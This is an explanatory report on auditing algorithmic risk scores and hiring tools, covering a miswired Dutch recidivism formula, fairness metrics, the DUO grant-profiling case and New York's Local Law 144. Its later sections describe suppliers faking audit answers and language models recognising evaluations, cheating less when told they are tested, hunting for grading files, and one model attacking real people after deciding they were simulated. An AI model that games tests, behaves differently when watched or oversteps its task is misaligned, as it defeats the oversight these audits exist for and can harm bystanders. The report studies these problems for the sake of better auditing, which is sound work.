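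### Which evidence would have exposed the faults

All these weaknesses of the model were documented. The Dutch study reported the AUC and the missing variables, and its supplement listed the differing definitions. A process auditor with some statistical training could have found them without examining the software.

A process audit would also have found that the service had no regular validation, no single person or body responsible for the scores, and too little software testing. An auditor who asked for a record of anyone checking the installed program against the published formula would have received nothing, which would have been a useful finding. But the audit would not have revealed that the formulas were swapped. The service used three other risk scores, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, which also had no impact assessments or regular validation. The Inspectorate found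 no faults in how the software calculated them, so the same weak controls had produced three correct installations and one incorrect one. An auditor might have caught the swap by comparing the functional design with the published study, but only if the design contained the error, and most process auditors no longer make that comparison.

An auditor could have detected the swap from outcome records by comparing the predicted number of reoffenders with the actual number. Suppose the auditor had collected the scores of people who had never been in detention and checked two years later who had reoffended. The AUC would not have revealed the swap, because both formulas rank these people in the same order. But among 400 of them whose weights add up to zero, the software would have predicted 217 reoffenders and the correct formula about 172. Chance would rarely move the actual number more than 20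 away from 172, so the software's error would have been clear.

An oversight body could not have told from the high scores alone that the model was wrongly installed, because a correctly installed model's scores could also look too high. Reoffending may have fallen since 2012, the treatment the service recommends may work, and people whom a judge keeps in detention have little opportunity to reoffend. The wrong drug weight would have been even harder to find, because it shifts the risk by less than two percentage points in the example below.

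Queries would have worked much better. An auditor could have entered three invented people whose answers differed only on detention, and calculated by hand what the published formula gives. The software's results in the table follow from the faults the Inspectorate described. To keep the arithmetic short, the weights add up to zero and the example ignores the separate weight for length of detention.

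| Invented person | Published formula | Service's software |
|---|---|---|
| Never detained | 42.9% (medium) | 54.3% (high) |
| Detained for three months | 54.3% (high) | 54.3% (high) |
| Detained for nine months | 54.3% (high) | 42.9% (medium) |

The first query reveals an error and suggests that it is a swap, because 54.3% is exactly the prisoners' result. The third query confirms this. The second query's result looks fine, so an auditor who tried only short detentions would have missed the swap.

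An auditor who has worked out the swap can check the drug weight with one more query, in which the person who has never been in detention also misuses drugs. The auditor would expect 72.2%, but the software would return 70.4%. Even if the screen showed only whole percentages, a result of 70% would imply a weight between about 0.48 and 0.52, below the published 0.571.

The second fault would have stayed hidden because the swap cancelled it out. If a programmer had corrected only the swap, people with short detentions, who made up three quarters of all prisoners in the validation sample, would have moved from the right formula to the wrong one. The auditor would have had to repeat the queries after the repair, and the Inspectorate recommends checking the software again after every change.

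A larger test can verify the installation in the strict sense. If an auditor draws 300 combinations of answers at random and every result matches the formula, the auditor can be 95% confident that the software is wrong on at most about 1% of combinations. At two minutes a form, this would take ten hours. The test could still miss a fault that affects only a rare combination, so it makes sense to add cases near the boundaries, such as detentions just under and just over six months. A perfect match would show that the service runs the published model, but it would not change that model's AUC of 0.68.

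All of this depends on the published formula. If a company had sold the service a secret score with the same swap in it, the auditor could enter the same three people and get the same results, but would have nothing to compare them with. The results would also look plausible. Fazel and colleagues found that shorter detention went with more violent reoffending, so an informed auditor might expect a lower risk after nine months than after three. Drug misuse would raise the risk, as it should. Entering the same person twice would give the same answer both times, so the check that might have caught Nissewaard's program would not reveal the swap.

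The auditor could ask the company to run the same invented people through its own copy of the model, then compare the results with the agency's. This needs no access to the formula, and it would catch a fault that the agency introduced during installation. That was the situation with OxRec, whose developers, according to Fazel, had no part in the Dutch installation. If the company had installed the software itself, both copies could contain the same swap, and the comparison would not reveal it.

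## Fairness measured from outputs

Even if the probation service's software matched the published formula perfectly, the formula might still treat groups unequally. To check, an auditor has to compare the system's outputs for members of different groups. The auditor can do this without the formula or the code, but needs a definition of equal treatment, enough people in each group and a way to tell which group each person belongs to.

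### Three definitions and the data they need

A system might use a score to flag people for a fraud investigation. F = 1 means that the system flags a person, Y = 1 means that the person broke the rules, and A and B are the two groups being compared. P(F = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the system flags.

Demographic parity is the statistical parity defined earlier, with a tolerated gap of zero:

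P(F = 1 | A) = P(F = 1 | B).

An auditor can check this fairness measure using only the system's outputs and each person's group. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure for that reason.

Equal error rates require two equalities:

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, B)

P(F = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, B).

The upper line requires equal false positive rates, so honest people in both groups run the same risk of being wrongly flagged. The lower line requires the system to miss the same share of rule-breakers in each group. Researchers call the two conditions together equalized odds, and the lower one alone equal opportunity.

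Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. For every score s,

P(Y = 1 | score = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, B) = s.

If a risk score is calibrated across groups, then 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3, for example, should have broken the rules. If a system only flags people without scoring them, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, where precision is the share of flagged people who broke the rules. The comparison of Black and White patients with the same risk score, described earlier, was a test of calibration.

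Equal error rates and calibration both depend on Y, the true outcome. Agencies often know Y only for the cases they investigated, as in Nissewaard. Recorded outcomes can also be skewed. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicted reoffending, and focused on demographic parity because re-arrests in the United States have a history of racial bias. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some people counted as correctly flagged in that group would have been counted as wrongly flagged in the other.

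### Why the definitions conflict

The definitions can conflict when the groups have different base rates, the share of people in each group who break the rules. In this invented example, the base rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule-breakers | 200 | 100 |
| Rule-breakers flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Honest people flagged | 120 | 60 |
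| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Share of rule-breakers missed | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |
| Share of group flagged | 24% | 12% |

A flagged person is equally likely to have broken the rules in either group, and the system misses the same share of rule-breakers in each. But an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

Better programming can't remove this difference while the precision and the share missed stay as they are. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of its rule-breakers whom the system flags, and v the precision. In a group of N people, the system correctly flags ptN. A precision of v means that it also flags ptN(1 − v)/v honest people. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N honest people in the group gives

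false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If t and v are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates also match, the system makes no false accusations, or it catches nobody. To raise group B's false positive rate to 15% in the example, the agency would have to flag 135 of its honest members, and precision in that group would fall from 50% to 31%.

Even a system that makes no errors can fail demographic parity. If 20% of one group and 10% of the other break the rules, a system that flags all the rule-breakers and nobody else will flag the two groups at different rates.

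An auditor can measure all these rates but cannot tell from the measurements which of them ought to be equal. An honest recipient has reason to care about the false positive rate, while an agency with few investigators will care about precision. Someone who suspects that the base rates reflect years of one-sided checking may trust only demographic parity.

This kind of disagreement arose over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica compared its error rates for Black and White defendants and reported a racial disparity. The company behind the tool replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Zaccour and colleagues attribute disputes like this largely to auditors' poor access to data. Better data could have settled some of the arguments over method, but both claims can be true of the same system, as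 the table shows. A legislature, a court or the agency therefore has to choose the definition of fairness and defend that choice.

### How many people an auditor needs

Suppose a hiring tool selects 150 of 500 men and 120 of 500 women, or 30% and 24%. The fairness gap is six percentage points. The impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 24/30 = 0.80.

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact on a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing the Audits* that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination. The tool in the example just passes. If it had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.79.

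A verdict that depends on one applicant is fragile. For two independent groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the gap is approximately

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Here it comes to 5.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be between 0.5 and 11.5 points. The matching range for the impact ratio is about 0.65 to 0.98. The auditor has fairly good evidence of some gap, but can't tell whether the tool's true ratio is above or below four-fifths.

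The auditor needs about 3,770 people per group to reduce the margin to two points at the same selection rates. Halving the margin requires four times as many people. With a two-point margin, an auditor who observed a three-point gap could be confident that the true gap was no more than five points.

Small samples can give the wrong answer about which group a model flags more often. In one of Zaccour and colleagues' simulations, the model flagged Black people more often than White people, by seven percentage points. The reverse appeared in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of samples of 500. Sampling error alone would probably produce fewer reversals, because the researchers also retrained the model on different splits of the data and resampled the results, which adds variation that an auditor of one finished model would not face.

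The problem is worse for intersecting groups, such as women of one ethnic minority. Suppose such a group makes up 2% of 1,000 applicants, or 20 people, and the tool selects about 24% of them, compared with 30% of a comparison group of 500. The gap is still six points, but the margin of error is now about 19 points. Reducing that margin to two points would take roughly 1,830 members of the small group, even with a comparison group 25 times as large, and therefore a pool of about 92,000 applicants.

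Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 combinations, or 13 comparisons with a reference group. If a tool treated every group alike and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 49% chance that at least one gap looked significant at the usual 5% threshold. Auditors can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, but they need even more people to detect a real gap.

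### What the agency has to hand over

An auditor can calculate every rate in the table above from four counts per group, together called a confusion matrix: flagged and unflagged rule-breakers, and flagged and unflagged honest people. Zaccour and colleagues give the example of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which in 2021 had only confusion matrices for the tax administration's childcare benefit algorithm and could not query the model. Its comparison of the groups still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

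An agency can protect people's privacy by adding random noise to the counts. In the simulations, results were usable even for samples of 1,000 when the noise averaged about two people per count. For samples above 5,000, they were usable with about ten times as much noise. The auditor has to know the sample size and the amount of noise, and can't regroup the data to investigate an unexpected result.

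Individual records allow that only if they are complete. Zaccour and colleagues removed fields from records before running them through a model that predicted public health insurance coverage. Removing just the two or three least important fields made the fairness estimates unreliable. When the true gap was large, missing fields tended to make it look smaller. An auditor who doesn't know which fields the model uses may never notice that some are missing.

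Some organisations instead offer synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, but these performed worst. All four generators tested understated disparities, and data from one of them, PrivBayes, made groups appear equal whatever the real gap was. An oversight body should therefore refuse synthetic records for this purpose and ask for noisy counts if it can't get real records.

### When nobody has recorded the group

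European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, religion and health, so an agency may have no record of who belongs to the groups an auditor has to compare. The EU's AI Act allows an exception if the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it is still unclear how this fits with privacy law. Auditors sometimes guess people's origin from surnames or postcodes, though Zaccour and colleagues cite research that found such guesses unreliable for measuring disparities.

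Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, scored students to decide whom to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The score depended on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. It ran from 0 to 180, and 60 or more counted as high risk. Staff then selected students from the ranked lists for checks and home visits.

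Journalists raised the alarm in 2023 after lawyers told them that 367 of the 376 students they represented in these cases had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO hired to investigate. This was a good reason to look further, but it couldn't be used to measure the gap because it covered only students whom DUO had accused and who had then found a lawyer. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that the early research relied on surnames and estimates because there were no hard figures on students' origin.

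Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied those figures in May 2024. It holds records of where people and their parents were born, and it gave DUO and the foundation counts for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, so nobody had to reveal an individual student's origin. The counts covered all 248,650 students who were receiving the grant on 1 February 2014, so they have no sampling error. If the records are accurate, the counts verify the gap for that date.

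Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that the algorithm rated students with a non-European migration background high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff selected them for a check 6.2 times as often. Among students the algorithm rated high-risk, those with a non-European migration background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. An audit of the algorithm's outputs alone would have missed most of the disparity, which arose when staff chose whom to check.

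Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse. This is close to a comparison of false positive rates, but it measures these visits as a share of all students in each group, because nobody knows how many students were honest.

Most auditors can't get such counts. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested what an auditor could have found without them. They examined data on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019 and used demographic parity, partly because DUO had established the true outcome for only 3,179 of the students.

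Their method, called clustering, sorts people into groups without data on their origin. The program starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which high-risk ratings vary most and splits it into two groups, each made up of students with similar education, age and distance, until the clusters reach a minimum size. The researchers formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the remaining 20%, to avoid mistaking a chance pattern in the first part for a real difference. They also corrected for the number of comparisons.

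For 2014, they left out students whose distance to their parents was unknown, and the program sorted the other 214,599 into three clusters. They then used the official counts to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Typical students in the cluster | Students | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
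| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational, close to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Clustering identified the right students, but the first three columns are not evidence of discrimination. A risk score is meant to rate some people higher than others, so the program would find unequal clusters even in a lawful system. Only the last column connects the clusters to origin, and its data came from Statistics Netherlands. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for the foundation that developed the tool, accept that clustering can't establish prohibited discrimination and present it as a starting point for human experts.

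Clustering can also understate the gap. If origin made no difference within a cluster, the table would imply high-risk ratings for about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others, a ratio of roughly 1.5. The direct count gave a ratio of 2.0. The two calculations don't cover exactly the same students, but the difference suggests that origin also mattered within the clusters. An oversight body that needs a number should therefore ask the statistics office for group counts first, and use clustering to decide which combinations to ask about.

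### Changing only the protected attribute

An auditor with query access can test the system on invented people, which avoids the need for real people's group labels. In a paired query, the auditor submits two cases that are identical except for a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. If the system gives each case the same answer every time but the two answers differ, that one pair proves that the attribute affected the result. For example, OxRec would give different estimated risks of violent reoffending for two invented people who differed only in sex.

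Paired queries would have shown no difference at DUO because the algorithm had no field for origin. Two students with the same education, age and distance from their parents always got the same score, wherever their parents were born. The gap came from proxies, neutral-looking characteristics that correlate with a protected one. In 2014, 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, against 13.2% at universities. Students who lived close to their parents were also more likely to have a non-European background. Age had the opposite effect, since the algorithm gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background tended to be older, but this did not cancel out the effect of education and distance.

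A paired test can miss a gap between groups, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system flags 40% of vocational students and 10% of university students, regardless of origin. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B are vocational students and the rest are university students, it flags 31% of group A and 19% of group B. An auditor who submits matched pairs finds no gap, because the pairs give both groups the same mix of education.

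The auditor could also change the proxies, for example by moving the second student closer to home. But there is no agreed answer to how far a student would have lived from their parents if those parents had been born elsewhere. To choose a realistic distance, the auditor needs statistics on the real population, which the paired test was meant to make unnecessary.

Biswas and colleagues similarly conclude that queries in general have to represent the people the system serves. A single auditor may not have enough realistic cases, so they propose that hospitals, employers and civil society organisations each query a model with their own cases and share only the counts. Participants should add up the counts before calculating the gap, since an average of local gaps can even have the wrong sign. Dishonest participants can distort the pooled result. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors and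 a true gap of 23 points, two participants who sent invented counts made the model look fair. To counter this, the researchers give less weight to any participant whose reports are inconsistent over time.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of outputs. An employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

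An independent auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" because the law covers only this kind of bias, and only by race and gender. The law sets no minimum ratio. As the City of New York (2025) acknowledges, it also does not require employers to act on the results, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

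If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the sample's median, but an employer may use a different cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 consists of 14 men and six women. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.43.

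The data come from employers and suppliers. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits in 44 published reports, and 75% of the reports used historical data from real hiring. The law allows auditors to pool such data from several employers, so one employer's report may contain few or none of its own applicants, and readers often couldn't tell whether this was the case. Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law permits if there is too little historical data. In one case the test data included scores from a random number generator, which reveal nothing about the tool.

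Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing ratios that are mostly noise, but it has often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants from the results.

Missing labels are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and some audits had more applicants without labels than with them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no label, a group's selection rate must lie between two bounds:

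selected/(known + x) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + x)/(known + x),

where "known" is the number of applicants recorded in the group and "selected" the number of those whom the tool selected. In the earlier example, suppose that 100 more people had applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 36.7%. With the men's rate held at 30%, the reported impact ratio of 0.80 could really be anything from 0.67 to 1.22.

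When the researchers applied these bounds to the published audits that gave the number of missing labels, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure is close to a worst case because it assumes all the unlabelled applicants belong to one group. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that unlabelled applicants were distributed like the labelled ones. Auditors could narrow the bounds by publishing the selection rate of the unlabelled applicants, which the tool has already determined.

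As published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is not a reliable estimate of how many tools discriminate, because an audit that compares a dozen small groups will often find a low ratio by chance, and the missing labels could hide a gap as easily as create one.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, their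 auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and produced 20% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

These were 17 potential violations, not 17 offending companies. Nobody has established how many were real, and the city declined to investigate all of them fully. The potential violations also don't show that any tool was biased. But the difference between one and 17 suggests that the city's reviewers were not reading the audits closely. DLA Piper adds that the reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

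The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review did not cover employers that had published none. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of them. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. The city relies mainly on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department. The city agreed to adopt ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

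### What a gap leaves unexplained

Even a complete count can hide differences between subgroups. In 2019, DUO's algorithm rated students with a non-European background high-risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin, which looks close to parity. But many students who had migrated from outside Europe had no known parental address, so the algorithm put them in a separate "unknown" category. Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories. Statistics Netherlands does not record grandparents' origin, so no one could test how the algorithm treated migrants' grandchildren. New York's required audits do not cover age or disability.

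Outputs also don't show the reason for a gap. The Dutch counts show that staff selection made the disparity larger, but not why. The foundation found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, and suggested that work instructions, such as a rule excluding student houses from home visits, might have contributed. It also could not determine whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO had found more misuse among them, but it had also checked them far more. A random sample of students would have avoided this problem, but DUO's samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small.

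A gap between groups can be lawful. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing grant fraud is a legitimate aim. To judge whether DUO's criteria were appropriate, the agency needed to know which recipients had actually misused their grants, so that the criteria could be tested as predictors of misuse.

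On 1 March 2024, before the official counts arrived, the minister apologised for indirect discrimination, relying on earlier research by the consultancy PwC (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024). In a written answer, the government conceded that the type of education was too weakly correlated with misuse to justify using it (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria, which made DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful, Computable reports. The same twofold gap in high-risk ratings might have been lawful if the criteria had predicted misuse well and no less harmful method had been available.

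## Whether the system tested is the system in use

An auditor who queries a risk score and finds no fairness gap has measured only the answers the system returned. To conclude anything about the people the agency investigates, the auditor must also assume that the same system scores their cases and behaves the same way. This kind of assumption failed with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal, along with a 1990s dispute over a software benchmark, as evidence that companies can engineer test results.

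### The argument from indistinguishable answers

North and South, the two invented agencies from the earlier thought experiment, can illustrate the problem. North's model flags 4% of single parents and 4% of everybody else, while South's flags 8% and 4%. Suppose the supplier runs both models on its own servers, and an auditor asks to query South's. The argument against relying on the answers has four steps:

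1. The supplier can recognise the auditor's queries. They may come through a special account, arrive in a single afternoon or describe people who do not exist.
2. The supplier can answer them from a model or rule other than the one that scores real recipients. In this case it can use North's model.
3. Any finite set of answers fits both a fair deployed system and an unfair one. The auditor would receive exactly the same list if South really did use North's model.
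4. The answers alone therefore cannot verify that South's deployed system is fair.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) treats this kind of audit as a game between auditor and provider, and calculates how vulnerable the audit is to manipulation. In this game, the auditor often has no access to the model, training data, code or documentation, and so has nothing to compare the answers with.

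The supplier can mislead the auditor because it can recognize the auditor's queries. If it could not tell them from real ones, it would have to treat both alike. The auditor could then detect South's four-point gap by testing a random sample of 1,000 single parents and 1,000 other people, with a margin of error of about two points.

If the supplier can recognise the auditor's queries, a larger sample helps little. Suppose an auditor starts out 50% confident that a system is fair, and believes that one in ten suppliers of unfair systems would fake their answers. Suppose the auditor also sends enough queries that every fair system passes and unfair ones pass only by faking. A pass then raises the auditor's confidence to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. More queries can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about the supplier's honesty. A fail is more trustworthy, since few suppliers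 would make a fair system look unfair.

### Fairer answers for the auditor

Researchers use the term fairwashing for making an unfair system look fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a social media platform that automatically removes harmful posts. The platform could run a more lenient model during the audit and then go back to a stricter one that treats some groups unfairly.

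A company could mislead an auditor without a second model. Some methods designed to reduce bias adjust a model's outputs until different groups get similar results. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) notes that the same methods can simulate manipulation of an audit. A company that applied them only to the auditor's queries would leave its real decisions unchanged.

The supplier might have to change very few answers to pass. In the audit of 2,000 people, South's model would flag 80 of the 1,000 single parents and 40 of the 1,000 others, a gap of four percentage points. If the rule allows a gap of three points, the supplier can pass by reversing ten answers, or 0.5% of the total.

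### Substituted models and silent updates

A supplier may also switch models for reasons unrelated to the audit, for example to use a smaller one that costs less to run. If the auditor gets the same substitute as everyone else, testing its outputs still tests the system in use. But the paperwork becomes misleading, because the impact assessment and the description of the training data are about a model that nobody is using.

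The problem is worse if the supplier substitutes the model only some of the time. Suppose the contracted model wrongly flags 5% of honest recipients and a cheaper one wrongly flags 9%, and the supplier uses the cheaper one for the 30% of cases that arrive at busy times. The overall false positive rate is 6.2%, but an auditor who sends all the test queries at night, when few cases arrive, will measure about 5%.

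A supplier can change the version in use without announcing it, so the system in use may differ from the one tested even if nobody recognises or deceives the auditor. New York City's hiring law requires a yearly bias audit, so a supplier that updates its tool every month could release eleven more versions before the next audit. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for auditing systems throughout their use.

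An auditor can check whether the tested version is still running by submitting the same cases every month. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, any changed answer means the model has been updated. The auditor then has to measure the fairness gap again, because a changed answer does not show whether the gap has grown or shrunk. A dishonest supplier can easily recognise repeated cases, so it makes sense to hold some back and replace others each time.

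### Models that recognise a test

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can infer from the wording of a task that somebody is probably testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can occur without the supplier intending it. A simple risk score like OxRec cannot recognise a test because it only adds up weights.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it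 was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Rates like this were much lower not long ago. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) summarises a talk in which Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research gave figures of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some models searched for the files that would be used to grade them. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

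These percentages can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The 96% counts every run in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be being tested, including any in which it then dismissed the idea. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own figure for the same model, which is 43%. To get that figure, an investigator used tools that read the model's internals, and a judge then counted only the transcripts in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Three earlier Anthropic models scored between 32% and 36% on this measure.

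A high rate of suspicion also doesn't show that a model can tell tests from real use. Suppose half of a model's tasks are tests, and it suspects a test in 96% of those and in 90% of real tasks. When it suspects a test, the chance that it is in one is only about 52%, up from 50%. An evaluator therefore also needs to know how often the model suspects a test in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, looked at both how inclined and how able four models were to distinguish evaluation from deployment.

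### What recognition does to behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it always does, which Anthropic encourages in its published guidance for its models. But cheema complains that the company has published little or nothing about how much recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look better than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This tentative result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, which peralice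 picked because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing. Hobbhahn described a similar effect, in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

Research at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its interpretation of the test's purpose did matter. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models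 that most often stated a wrong objective. A model might, for example, mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

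A test result is therefore less certain when the model recognises the test, and recognition alone doesn't tell an auditor which way to correct the result. The auditor has to measure the effect for the particular model and test, for instance by running the same tasks with and without cues that give the test away. These experiments were about cheating and safety, so their figures can't be applied to fairness gaps. But a language model that screens job applications might also recognise a bias test, and its answers could change as a result. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals, to deal with awareness that the model does not put into words.

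### Queries that look like ordinary use

If auditors send their queries through ordinary users, neither the supplier nor the model should be able to distinguish them from real ones. This would restore the assumption that the system treats the auditor like everybody else. Biswas and colleagues simply assume that a platform can't distinguish their participants' queries from regular traffic. Their method relies heavily on this assumption, because they disregard all the company's documents as self-reported and trust only the system's answers.

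The assumption that the system tested is the system in use is plausible for a public chatbot, if the queries look natural. Two job applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex will stand out if they arrive one after the other from the same account. The auditor can spread them over several weeks and many users, and vary the wording. But different wording can also change the answers, so the auditor will need more pairs.

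To check a risk score used in a back office, an auditor would need the agency's help. The agency could add invented recipients to the files it normally sends to the supplier, then remove them before an officer investigates them. This would work against a dishonest supplier, but not against a dishonest agency, which would know which recipients were invented.

Developers can make tests of language models more realistic by using real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes the beginnings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and simulates how a new model would have responded, partly to avoid signs that would show the model it is being tested. Most outside auditors don't have such conversations, but they can use public collections. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from one, WildChat, had five of its models write new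 final replies and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with estimates from real use. OpenAI cautions that people now use AI differently, so older public conversations may not bring out the same failures.

### Records of real decisions

Outcome records avoid the problem of test queries being recognized as tests, because the system produced the records while deciding real cases. The auditor can again assume that the answers come from the deployed system, as long as the records are genuine and the auditor chooses which ones to examine.

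If the supplier chooses which records an auditor sees, it can mislead the auditor without forging anything. Suppose South has scored 10,000 single parents and flagged 800 of them. If the auditor asks for 1,000 records, the supplier could select 40 flagged people and 960 others. Each record would match the person's file, but the flag rate in the sample would be 4% instead of 8%. An auditor who drew 1,000 records at random from the full log would expect about 80 flagged people and would almost never get as few as 40.

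The log may be incomplete, and an auditor needs an independent source to check. Lawyers, complaints offices and court files can supply the names of people who were investigated after the system flagged them. If somebody had deleted one in twenty of these people's records at random, looking up 60 of them in the log would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

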